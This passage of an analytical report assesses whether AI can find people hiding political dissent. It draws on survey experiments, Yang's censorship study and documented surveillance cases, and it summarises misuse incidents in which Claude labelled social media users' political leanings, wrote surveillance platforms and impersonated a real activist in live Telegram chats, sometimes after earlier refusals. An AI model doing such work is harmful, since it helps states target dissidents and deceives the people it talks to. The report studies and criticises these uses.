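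Shared errors also limit how many innocent people get flagged. Jensen and colleagues criticise an estimate that monthly screening with a 0.1% error rate would wrongly identify as many as 3 million Americans a year. The estimate treated each month's errors as largely independent, which could inflate the total up to tenfold. A test run on similar records each month would mostly flag the same people again.

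### Does rarity make such searches useless?

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that predictive data mining is poorly suited to finding terrorists. They compare it to testing for a disease that affects one American in 1,000, using a test that detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Testing all 300 million Americans would find 297,000 cases, but would also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. They argue that a search for terrorists would produce false alarms on a similar scale, using up investigators' time and violating the rights of innocent people. They add that attacks are too few and too varied for a program to learn a pattern.

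The first argument depends on how much harm a false positive does. Jonas and Harper accept that companies profit from junk mail even though more than 90% of recipients don't respond, because each wasted letter costs about a dollar. They consider the same error rate intolerable in a terrorism investigation. A government that didn't share their concerns about civil liberties or wasted police time could reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

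One of Jonas and Harper's own examples shows that a list can be mostly wrong and still informative. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the owner of a data company used commercial records to list the 1,200 people in America he considered most threatening. The list included five of the 19 hijackers. More than 99% of it was wrong, as Jonas and Harper emphasise, but hijackers were about 66,000 times more common on the list than in the population. Their better objection is that he made the list after the attack, when the hijackers' identities and methods were already known.

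Taipale (2007) replied to Jonas and Harper in his US Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He agreed that a single yes-or-no test for something very rare will produce mostly false positives, even if it is 99.9% accurate. But he argued that real systems work in stages and collect more data only on people who remain under suspicion, so any improvement over chance helps analysts decide where to spend their time.

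In the worked example, an officer has to check 100 people at random to find one dissident, but only about 26 from the flagged list. Ranking people by score helps more. If the police can interview only 12,500 people, they would find about 125 dissidents by choosing at random and, under the bell-curve assumption, about 2,600 by choosing the people with the highest scores.

Taipale wanted governments to use such rankings only to guide investigations, with no automatic penalty for a match and with oversight by courts and the legislature. A secret police force can use the ranking without these safeguards, and it may also skip the second stage. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) model a dictator who has poor information about who his enemies are. In their model, the dictator knowingly imprisons and kills people who are not enemies, and they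 compare this prediction with records of Stalin's three major repressions. Such a dictator might act on a ranking even if its precision were only 3.9%.

The group's rarity is therefore a strong reason not to treat a flag as proof of disloyalty, but a much weaker reason to think the search would be harmless or useless to the government.

### Punishing too many or missing too many

Even a ruler who doesn't care about innocent people may be harmed by punishing them. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a "calibration dilemma". A low cut-off for treating someone as an opponent catches more opponents but also punishes more loyal people, who may then turn against the government. A high cut-off avoids this but leaves opponents free to organise. They expect governments to alternate between the two, tightening controls until people protest and then abruptly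 loosening them.

The main example is China's "zero Covid" policy. Phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Protests against the restrictions spread nationwide in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on December 7.

The example is weak evidence about searches for dissidents. The codes were meant to control a disease, and the lockdowns affected almost everyone, so people could see that others shared their grievances. But someone whom a model wrongly flags as a dissident may never find out, especially if the only result is that the police read more of their messages. In another of their cases, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, which was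 deliberate abuse of the system rather than a calibration error.

Some evidence also suggests that surveillance with imperfect technology can suppress protest. According to MIT News, *AI-tocracy* (2023), a paper by Beraja and colleagues on facial recognition in China, concludes that wider use of the technology quells dissent. Facial recognition identifies people who are already in view of a camera, which is easier than inferring what someone secretly believes. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps governments with such tasks and can sort leads for human reviewers.

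That second concession weakens the dilemma, because a government doesn't have to use one cut-off for everything. It could quietly monitor the 206,000 people flagged in the example, question the few thousand with the highest scores, and arrest only those against whom it finds other evidence. It would still make both kinds of error, but most of its false positives would cause it few problems. The people it monitored would still lose their privacy, whether or not they knew.

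### Would better models ease the choice?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't remove the dilemma. The first of their three reasons is that real threats are rare. If only 10 people in a million are threats, a system that is 99% accurate will find most of them but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

A better model could lower the error rate, though. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the same search would flag about 100 innocent people along with the 10 threats, few enough for a police force to investigate by hand. The National Research Council points out that a more accurate test can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Reducing one increases the other only when accuracy is fixed.

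For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate can be no higher than recall multiplied by the prior odds. With 80% recall, the limit is about 0.8% if 1% of people are dissidents, 0.08% if 0.1% are, and 0.0008% if 10 in a million are. A good model with rich data may achieve the first rate. The last seems very unlikely from ordinary text, because the text limits what any model can infer.

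Their second reason is that people adapt, for instance by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Language models should handle new slang better than keyword filters because they can often infer its meaning from context, but they can't read conversations that have moved offline. Taipale argues that evasion can itself give people away, and mentions that British forces in Northern Ireland watched the side roads near their roadblocks for drivers who turned off. But many loyal people also value their privacy, so treating evasion as suspicious would add false positives.

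Fear also makes it harder to train a model. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which the more a government represses people, the less their behaviour reveals about what they think. An earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censors become less accurate as repression increases, and that more data doesn't easily fix this but data from freer countries helps. Language models already learn from large amounts of text written in freer countries, so the problem may affect them less, though such text may be a poor guide to how a frightened person writes.

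The third reason is that officials and vendors distort the data. Local officials may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and a better model trained on their reports would learn the distortions more faithfully. A central government could avoid some of this distortion by having a model read citizens' posts directly, but it would still depend on local officials to investigate the people flagged. Lian puts more weight on this last step in a follow-up article six months later, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026). He accepts that AI gives autocrats unprecedented surveillance powers, but argues that they still rely on people to carry out repression, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

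## Surveys and experiments on hidden opposition

In China and Russia, surveys that let people conceal their individual answers find less support for the government than surveys that ask directly. The gap averages more than 25 percentage points in the largest Chinese study described here, though flaws in the method could explain much of it. Private disagreement is probably far more common than willingness to act on it, so the base rate in a search for opponents depends on which the government is looking for. It is also unclear how much a model could learn from text written by people who censor themselves.

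### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for expressing in public a political view that differs from the one held in private. It goes further than keeping quiet, as when someone applauds a president they privately oppose. People may do it because they fear punishment, but Kuran also had ordinary social pressure in mind, so it happens in democracies too.

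Asking people whether they falsify their views doesn't work, because anyone frightened enough to do it would also lie about it. A list experiment avoids this problem by having respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. The control group sees a few harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. The two groups are alike on average, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

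Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe a list experiment they ran in Russia in January 2015. The control group saw the names of three politicians and supported 1.11 of them on average. The treatment group saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's and supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 gives an estimate that 81% of people supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did.

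If someone in the treatment group answers "two", nobody can tell whether Putin is one of the two. But an answer of "four" shows that the person supports him, and "none" shows that they don't. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless items so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

The added privacy makes the estimates less precise. With about 1,600 respondents, the 95% confidence interval was 85% to 88% for the direct question and 70% to 91% for the list experiment. Researchers also can't tell from a list experiment which respondents hold the sensitive view, so they can't use it to test a model's guesses about individuals.

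### Support for the government in China

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. They set quotas for age, gender, income and province to match the Chinese census. Everyone answered the direct questions before the list questions.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Estimate from lists |
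|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89% | just over 50% |

On average, people overstated their support by 25.5 or 28.5 points (the article gives both figures). Ethnic minorities seemed to conceal more than the Han majority. They were more likely to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments their support was about 20 points lower. A model that relied on people's stated views would wrongly predict that minorities support Xi more than Han respondents do.

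When the surveys asked directly about protesting against the government, 64% of people said they wouldn't join a protest, and 8% of those (about 5% of all respondents) gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% agreed that they wouldn't protest because they were afraid. The two questions weren't quite equivalent, because the direct one made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, and some of the 40% may feel both.

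Other list experiments in China have found smaller gaps. A face-to-face experiment from 2012–13 found a gap of only 4 points. Carter and colleagues think it offered too little anonymity, partly because some of its harmless items were easy to verify. They add that people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count list items on their fingers. Three later experiments that Hickel compares in *Support for government in China* estimated that between 62% and 77% of respondents trusted or supported the national leadership.

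### Putin and the war in Ukraine

When Frye and colleagues repeated their Russian experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap had grown. Between 63% and 69% of people said they supported Putin, but the lists put support at 40% to 54%. To check whether hidden opposition had risen sharply, the researchers ran placebo lists, in which the added name was someone they thought Russians could safely discuss, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. They also ran lists for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom people had good reason to fear supporting.

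| Added name and date | Support when asked directly | Estimate from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Fidel Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |

Measured with lists, support for Castro and the Soviet leader Brezhnev fell about as much as support for Putin did. Unless Russians were overstating their support for Castro, the lists themselves were lowering the estimates. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount the items on a longer list. They tentatively conclude that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. If deflation affected the Navalny list too, his true support was higher than 22%.

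The same problem appeared in June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 84% of respondents supported Putin, but estimated support was 63% using a list of politicians and 55% using a list of everyday statements. For Castro, the direct figure was 54%, and the estimates from the two kinds of list were 40% and 23%.

For *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), Chapkovski and Schaub recruited 3,000 Russians in April 2022 on Toloka, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Their list experiment included "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine" alongside payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. When asked directly, 68% supported the actions in Ukraine, compared with 53% in the list experiment. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), used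 different data and found a smaller gap, with 71% support when people were asked directly and 61% in the list experiment.

Deflation may explain part of this gap, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap was larger in some groups than in others. In the first survey, the gap was 20 points among people who dislike taking risks and close to zero among the rest, as we would expect if fear were the cause. In a later survey, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war, but the list experiment found about the same support among them as among others. Chapkovski and Schaub interpret this as viewers conforming to what they believe the majority thinks.

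Readers objected that a frightened person might not trust the list either and agree with every item to be safe. Only 3% of the treatment group agreed with all four items, but Chapkovski and Schaub accept that cautious people may still have hidden their views. Their respondents were also younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general.

### Could the same flaw explain the Chinese results?

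Carter and colleagues treat their list figures as an upper limit on support, because some respondents may have feared surveillance even when answering a list. The Russian placebo results suggest that the figures could instead be too low. A deflation of 22 points, as with Castro and Brezhnev in 2021, would lower 94% support for Xi to 72%, close to the 65–70% they found. It would account for a smaller share of the roughly 35-point gap on China's system of government. Their article reports no placebo list, so the size of any deflation is unknown.

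Careless answers can also lower a high estimate. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, which produces an estimate of 50% whatever they believe. If a quarter of respondents did this, true support of 90% would come out as 80%. More than 60% would have to answer at random to lower the estimate to 65%, which seems unlikely.

The Chinese lists may not have lowered the estimates. Frye and colleagues surveyed Russians face to face, and they cite an online list experiment that made Putin look more popular than he was.

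The finding about fear is more reliable, because the list experiment gave the higher figure and undercounting would have lowered it. Many Chinese people are probably afraid to protest, even if the share who privately oppose the government is uncertain. All these surveys are at least four years old.

### Disagreeing and being willing to act

People who don't support the government in a list experiment may oppose it, but they may also have no opinion, or think Denmark has a better system without wanting to change their own. Chapkovski and Schaub similarly warn that opposing the war is different from opposing Putin.

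People who oppose the government differ in how much they would risk. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how people respond to punishment, in which each person has a desired level of dissent and a level of boldness. Someone with strong opinions but little boldness may write much the same things as someone who is content.

Suppose that 300,000 people in a population of one million privately oppose the government, and 1,000 of them would help organise a protest. Even a model that identified every opponent without error would be a poor way to find organisers, because only one in 300 of the people it flagged would be an organiser. To find them, the police would need evidence of boldness, contacts or preparation, which may have little to do with the evidence that reveals a person's opinions.

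Surveys are a poor measure of willingness to act. In the Chinese study, 22% of people said directly that they would be willing to protest against the government, which is hard to explain given that respondents were afraid to express doubts about Xi. Some may have been thinking of a local grievance or answering carelessly, and saying yes in a survey is much easier than protesting.

The number of people willing to act can also change quickly, which Kuran used to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Ten people might all secretly oppose their government but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. The first would protest alone, the second and third would each wait for two others, the fourth for three, the fifth for four, and so on up to the tenth. At first, only one person protests. If the second becomes slightly braver and will join just one other, there are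 two protesters, which is enough for the third to join. The fourth then joins those three, and so on until all ten are protesting.

Nobody's opinion of the government changed, so a model that inferred all ten people's beliefs perfectly would have found ten opponents both before and after, and would not have predicted the protest.

### What remains in self-censored text

How much a writer's text reveals depends on what they do to hide their views. If they only avoid discussing politics, many cues remain, and GPT-4o still did better than chance on the posts left after Lee and colleagues' filter. A writer who also avoids mentioning hobbies or using slang that hint at their politics leaves less for a model to use.

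When nearly everyone praises the government, praise is weak evidence of support. False praise could mislead a model that relies on it, but a well-calibrated model would give it little weight. If 67% of people sincerely support Xi and 94% say they do, including all the sincere supporters, then 27 of every 94 people who profess support, or 29%, don't mean it. In the whole population, 33% don't support him, so hearing someone praise Xi would raise the probability that they support him only from 67% to 71%.

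Silence can also be a sign that people are hiding their views. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), by Shen and Truex, estimates how many people hold back by comparing how often they skip questions about the regime with how often they skip less sensitive political questions. A government could apply the same idea to posts by looking for people who comment on every news story except those about the leadership, but many of those people would probably be uninterested or careful rather than opposed.

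### Yang's experiment on censorship in China

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested his idea of an "authoritarian data problem" on AI that censors social media. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He approximated the methods of real censors by scoring the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content.

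Repression reduced the AI's accuracy more during crises, "when people reveal their true preferences", according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced. An AI trained on cautious posts has seen few examples of what people write when they stop being cautious, which probably explains why it is least reliable during crises, when the government most needs it.

Yang also tried two remedies. Adding more posts from Weibo, which is censored, barely helped, even in large amounts, because those posts had the same gaps. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly because they contained the kind of criticism missing from Weibo. Neither Farrell's account nor Yang's abstracts give accuracy figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

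Yang's experiment concerned the censorship of posts, which requires recognising forbidden opinions that people have expressed. Police searching for hidden dissidents have to identify people from text that leaves those opinions out. A crisis could make censorship harder but the police search easier, because people who had hidden their views would start to state them. Yang's results are good evidence that fear damages training data, but they don't show whether guarded text still reveals its author's politics.

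### Does it help that language models have read uncensored text?

A modern language model has arguably already received Yang's second remedy, since it learned from uncensored text, including writing by exiles. Yang (2024) agrees in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that such text could improve censorship. Yang and Roberts (2023) also describe data from democracies as valuable for repressive uses of AI in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*.

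However, much of the Chinese text that models learn from has passed through censorship. Yang (2024) notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. He also found that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia and found very different associations for concepts such as democracy and collective action.

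In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) argues that Weibo's coded language often doesn't resemble posts on Western platforms, so imported data are only partly useful. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, bases this claim on experience and didn't test it. He adds that in simulations, imported data didn't make up for the bias in censored data. This is compatible with Yang's result, because accuracy can improve significantly and still fall short of what it would be without repression.

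The reply is stronger for recognising hostile opinions than for inferring concealed beliefs. The most useful training data for the second task would pair people's guarded posts with what they really thought. Exiles who criticise the government on Twitter don't provide this, because their posts aren't guarded. A language model's training data probably includes memoirs by people who once hid their views, which could give it some information about how they behaved, but memoirs seldom include years of the author's everyday messages.

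### Coded language and changes in behaviour

People who expect censorship change how they write. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of 526 Weibo users, found that they censored themselves on various topics in posts, reposts and comments, and used several strategies to evade censors. According to Law, users write with homophones, puns and euphemisms, and keep replacing them as censors learn to recognize them. In 2022, people protesting China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor but were widely understood.

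A new code is hard even for a language model to interpret, because few people use it at first. Once a code becomes common, using it may reveal more about a person's politics than an ordinary complaint would, since loyal people have less reason to learn it.

Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the government can't collect examples of coded language to train its AI. Yang's experiment suggests this would only partly work, because open criticism in Chinese also improved the censorship model.

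Fear can change what people are willing to do as well as how they word their views. In research in Zimbabwe cited by Carter and colleagues, Lauren Young found that even mild fear made people less willing to dissent. If people learned that a model was reading their posts about music and cooking for signs of disloyalty, some would presumably start censoring those posts too. Testing the model on posts written before people knew about it would then overstate its accuracy on later posts.

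None of the studies discussed so far tested a language model on people known to be hiding dissent. The list experiments estimate how many such people there are without identifying them, and Yang tested the censorship of posts. Lee and colleagues studied Reddit and Debate.org users who had made their politics public. Self-censorship probably makes a model less accurate than it was on those users, but none of these studies measured by how much.

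## Reports of state surveillance with these tools

Governments use software to identify people they regard as political threats, and some now use language models for part of this work. None of the best-documented cases includes a credible figure for how often the software is right. Most of the recent cases involve people who had already spoken out, so they are weak evidence about efforts to find dissidents who have kept their views private.

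### The Xinjiang police platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide which residents to investigate. The Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there since late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps.

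Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the platform, and a security company reverse-engineered it. The researchers could see what officers had to record and what counted as suspicious. They never logged in or connected to the servers, so they could not see how the central system weighed this information.

The authorities collected data on everyone, including their height, car colour, phone location, electricity use and family ties. Grounds for suspicion included using more electricity than "normal", carrying a phone registered to someone else and often avoiding the front door. Officers also had to watch for 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp and many VPNs, which hide what a person does online.

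A resident could trigger most of these flags without expressing an opinion, so the IJOP resembles a search for hidden dissidents more than most of the later cases do. But it flagged unusual behaviour and didn't estimate what people believed. Human Rights Watch found that many of the behaviours, perhaps most, had no clear relationship to terrorism or extremism.

According to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from June 19 to 25, 2017.

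| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* says officials deemed almost everyone the system identified worthy of detention or internment. Officials sent 89% of those identified to camps, officially called "education and training", or to cells, excluding people they couldn't detain or didn't account for.

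That very high rate measures how often officials acted on a flag, not how often the flag was correct. Officials had strong reasons to act, because the app scored them on how well they carried out their tasks and official documents instructed that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The bulletin also called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks", so missing data counted against a person.

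There were many such gaps. The committee listed flags on people who had moved away, phones registered under other names, people using someone else's identity documents, and dead people whose documents were still in use. These are errors in matching records to people, and a better model of political belief wouldn't correct them.

The South China Morning Post describes a later Human Rights Watch report on another leak, a list of more than 2,000 Uyghurs detained in Aksu prefecture between 2016 and 2018. Officials had recorded about 10% of them as held for terrorism or extremism. Reasons for detaining others included being "born after the 1980s" and having "complex social ties". Even the 10% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism very broadly.

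Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that the Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Experts consulted by the ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the documents, judged them authentic. One expert, a specialist in classified Chinese documents, said they matched the official templates completely.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept revealed it in 2015 by publishing slides leaked by Edward Snowden. The NSA used phone metadata (records of whom people called, when and from where) to rank about 55 million people by how closely their habits resembled those of known couriers. The NSA was trying to infer a secret role rather than a political belief, and none of the data was public.

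Unlike the Xinjiang documents, the slides include error rates. With the cut-off set to catch half of the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%, or 0.008% for the best version. Among 55 million people, those rates would mean about 99,000 and 4,400 people wrongly flagged.

The test behind these figures was poor because the NSA had only seven known couriers, too few to estimate recall precisely. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, told Ars Technica in 2016 that this was very little data to train or test a model on. He added that if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on, the stated error rates would be far too optimistic.

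One of the highest-ranked people was Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who denied belonging to al-Qaeda. He travelled to meet militants for his job, so his phone records would look like a courier's. A search for dissidents based on contacts would probably make the same mistake about journalists, lawyers and relatives. The slides don't establish that SKYNET chose targets for drone strikes, though some press coverage suggested it did.

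### A commercial platform that labelled political leanings

The closest known parallel in state surveillance to the research on language models is a product that was still in its pilot stage when Anthropic found it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an account, banned in June 2026, that used Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic links the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools. The platform was probably meant for Arabic-speaking clients in the Gulf.

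The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned the posters' location, demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural) and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform also located diaspora users and classed them as supporters or opponents of the government.

These labels fed into briefings in formal Arabic, written to look like official government documents. The briefings broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives.

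Some of the users had probably stated their views publicly, since the operator also tracked particular hashtags. But a system that assigns a political leaning to every poster will also label people who never stated one. For those people, Claude did much the same task as GPT-4o did in the Debate.org and Reddit tests.

Anthropic gives no accuracy figure and doesn't mention any test by the operator. Claude's confidence ratings don't establish its accuracy either. GPT-4o's ratings were informative about American partisans, but Claude's may not have been informative about Iranians writing in Persian.

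The demographic labels could also have caused errors. For example, Claude could have taken "military" as a sign of support for the government and missed a soldier who opposed it.

How much such errors matter depends on what the customer wants. A customer who wants to know whether Kuwaitis are more critical than Saudis can tolerate many mistakes about individuals, as long as the mistakes affect both groups equally, but one who plans to question the people labelled as opponents can't rely on errors cancelling out.

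The same operator had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. It also used Claude to write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. Some of the fake handles came from what Anthropic calls a synthetic training corpus, so the operator may have developed the system partly on made-up users. If so, any results on those users would mainly show how well the system recognised invented opponents.

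In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of an S2T brochure found in leaked files from the Colombian military. The capabilities described in the brochure closely match what Anthropic saw in this case. According to the brochure, fake accounts could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect member lists, and later steps included phishing and breaking into devices. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had used those later steps against real targets before the ban.

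### The other cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic disrupted several other surveillance operations between January and July 2026 but gives no accuracy figures for any of them. The table also includes an operation by an Iranian opposition group, which Anthropic lists under influence operations. The last column is a judgement based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| Operation | Data | What the operators wanted to know | Views already public? |
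|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian security unit | 155,216 tweets | Which opposition accounts to monitor | Mostly |
| Chinese police and state security ("stability maintenance") | Social media, activist websites, a government database | Whom to question, watch or stop from petitioning | Mostly |
| Chinese "public opinion" contractor | 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day | How politically sensitive each item was | Yes |
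| Chinese religious affairs desk | Social media and other public sources | Biographies of religious figures and ways to put pressure on them | Mostly |
| Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Chats from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Who might be open to recruitment | Partly, within the groups |
| Malian intelligence platform | Calls and texts on about 25 million SIM cards | Identities and secret meetings | No |
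| Iranian opposition group | Over 500 social media channels and private chats | Political alignment, occupation and arrest history | Unclear |

The Iranian unit belonged to an organisation that had offices across the country's provinces and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit's analysis of the tweets named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, or about one for every 4,000 tweets. Such a short list suggests that the unit was looking for prominent critics, and someone who tweets only about football would be unlikely to appear on it.

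The unit's case-management system, which it shared with a second unit, is more worrying. Each person's file included their national ID, criminal record and beliefs, as well as an "action" tab. Anthropic doesn't explain how officers decided what to enter under beliefs. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests to build surveillance software.

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. In one of these cases, a police academy student used Claude to produce guidance naming 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean a coercive summons or close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier request. In another, a state security bureau wrote daily briefings on activists abroad and asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The authorities already knew of most of the targets,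 including people on official watchlists.

The officers also tried to identify people who were likely to file official grievances, so that they could intercept them before they did. This involves predicting behaviour, and could in principle identify people who hadn't complained yet. But people who had petitioned before would be the easiest to identify, and Anthropic doesn't describe any who hadn't.

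In Syria, an operator aligned with the Chinese government searched group chats for Uyghurs with money problems, relatives still in Xinjiang or signs of ideological disillusionment. Some of the targets belonged to armed units in the new Syrian army. Looking for disillusioned members of an armed group resembles looking for hidden dissidents, because both have good reason to conceal their doubts from the people around them. But the operator didn't need to classify everyone, because a recruiter can approach the most promising few and learn from their replies whether the guess was right.

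The Iranian opposition operation, which Anthropic links to an exiled group called the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), also relied on conversation. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist's writing style and hold live political conversations with his Telegram contacts, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

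A security service could also impersonate a person's trusted friend. People may tell such a friend what they would never post, so the agent wouldn't have to infer their politics from their recipes and film reviews. Accurate inference from ordinary text is therefore only part of the danger to people who hide their views.

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude as the main engineer for Lakana 360, a platform that covers all three national mobile operators. It can identify people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag users of VPNs and encryption, and produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Claude wrote much of the software, and the finished system uses language models on the service's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant but couldn't switch the platform off.

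The platform's known functions deal with people's identities and contacts. Anthropic doesn't say that the platform estimates political beliefs, but an officer could still draw conclusions about someone's politics from a dossier.

### Geedge and the plan to predict dissent

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. Many of its internal files leaked in 2025. In June 2026, NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported that the company was developing AI to predict who might criticise the government.

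The fullest account of the files is *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* by Benson and Goldstein (2026), two Vanderbilt University researchers whose team analysed them. It describes meeting minutes and progress reports in which Geedge's staff explored using language models to combine location histories, social ties, browsing activity and other intercepted data. The aim was to profile people deemed "harmful" and anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom.

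Of all the cases, this plan comes closest to a search for hidden dissidents, because it uses data that people never chose to publish and is meant to allow action before they protest. It is still only a plan, and the most recent files, from 2024, show that the project was running short of computing power, although NDTV describes the company as on the verge of turning science fiction into reality. Geedge's researchers discussed "GPU limitations" and then moved towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts about people and the links between them.

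Benson and Goldstein accept that the system's current capabilities are unclear and that it may predict less well than its designers hope. Research on digital traces gives some reason for doubt, since three months of browsing data revealed very little about the political attitudes of German volunteers. Geedge's data would be richer because location and contacts can show who attends the same meetings, but nobody has published a test of how well that combination predicts political dissent.

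They attribute the slowdown to American restrictions on chip exports and argue for keeping those restrictions strict. The timing fits, but the files come from a single company and the policy paper was written to support that recommendation. The Malian case also shows a limit to what chip controls could achieve. Modelling a whole population continuously may need a lot of computing power, but writing a dossier on one phone number needs much less, and Mali's intelligence service can do that on its own machines.

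Geedge has exported its monitoring systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The files don't show that it exported any predictive tool.

### Social media screening in the United States

Political screening with AI also happens in democracies. In 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the social media accounts of student-visa holders, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). News reports at the time said the aim was to revoke the visas of students who appeared to support Hamas. The same year, Immigration and Customs Enforcement invited bids for AI to monitor "behavioral and social media sentiment" and classify it as positive, neutral or negative.

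Agencies have also monitored protesters and journalists on both the left and the right. In 2021 a US Postal Service program used AI-enabled tools to follow posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns and 5G phone masts. Many of the posts came from right-leaning accounts.

These programs mostly classify stated opinions, but they can still make errors. Sentiment is a particularly crude measure, because a post mourning the victims of an attack and a post denouncing the government's response could both count as negative. The software would also have to recognise quotation and sarcasm. *Stop the Chill* includes no error rate for any of these programs.

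A wrong label could force someone on a student visa to leave the country. The programs may also change what people write. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that people who expect such monitoring are less willing to publish critical opinions. It wants Congress to bar federally funded police forces from analysing the sentiment of whole populations.

Calls for bids and announcements are evidence of what an agency wanted to buy or intended to do, not of how well the tools work or how many people lost a visa because of them.

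### Cheaper surveillance of the same people

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but is not fundamentally changing whom governments target. The company's cases mostly support this. China's targets included Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and Hong Kong democrats, and Iran's included minorities and opponents abroad. Both governments were watching these groups long before language models existed.

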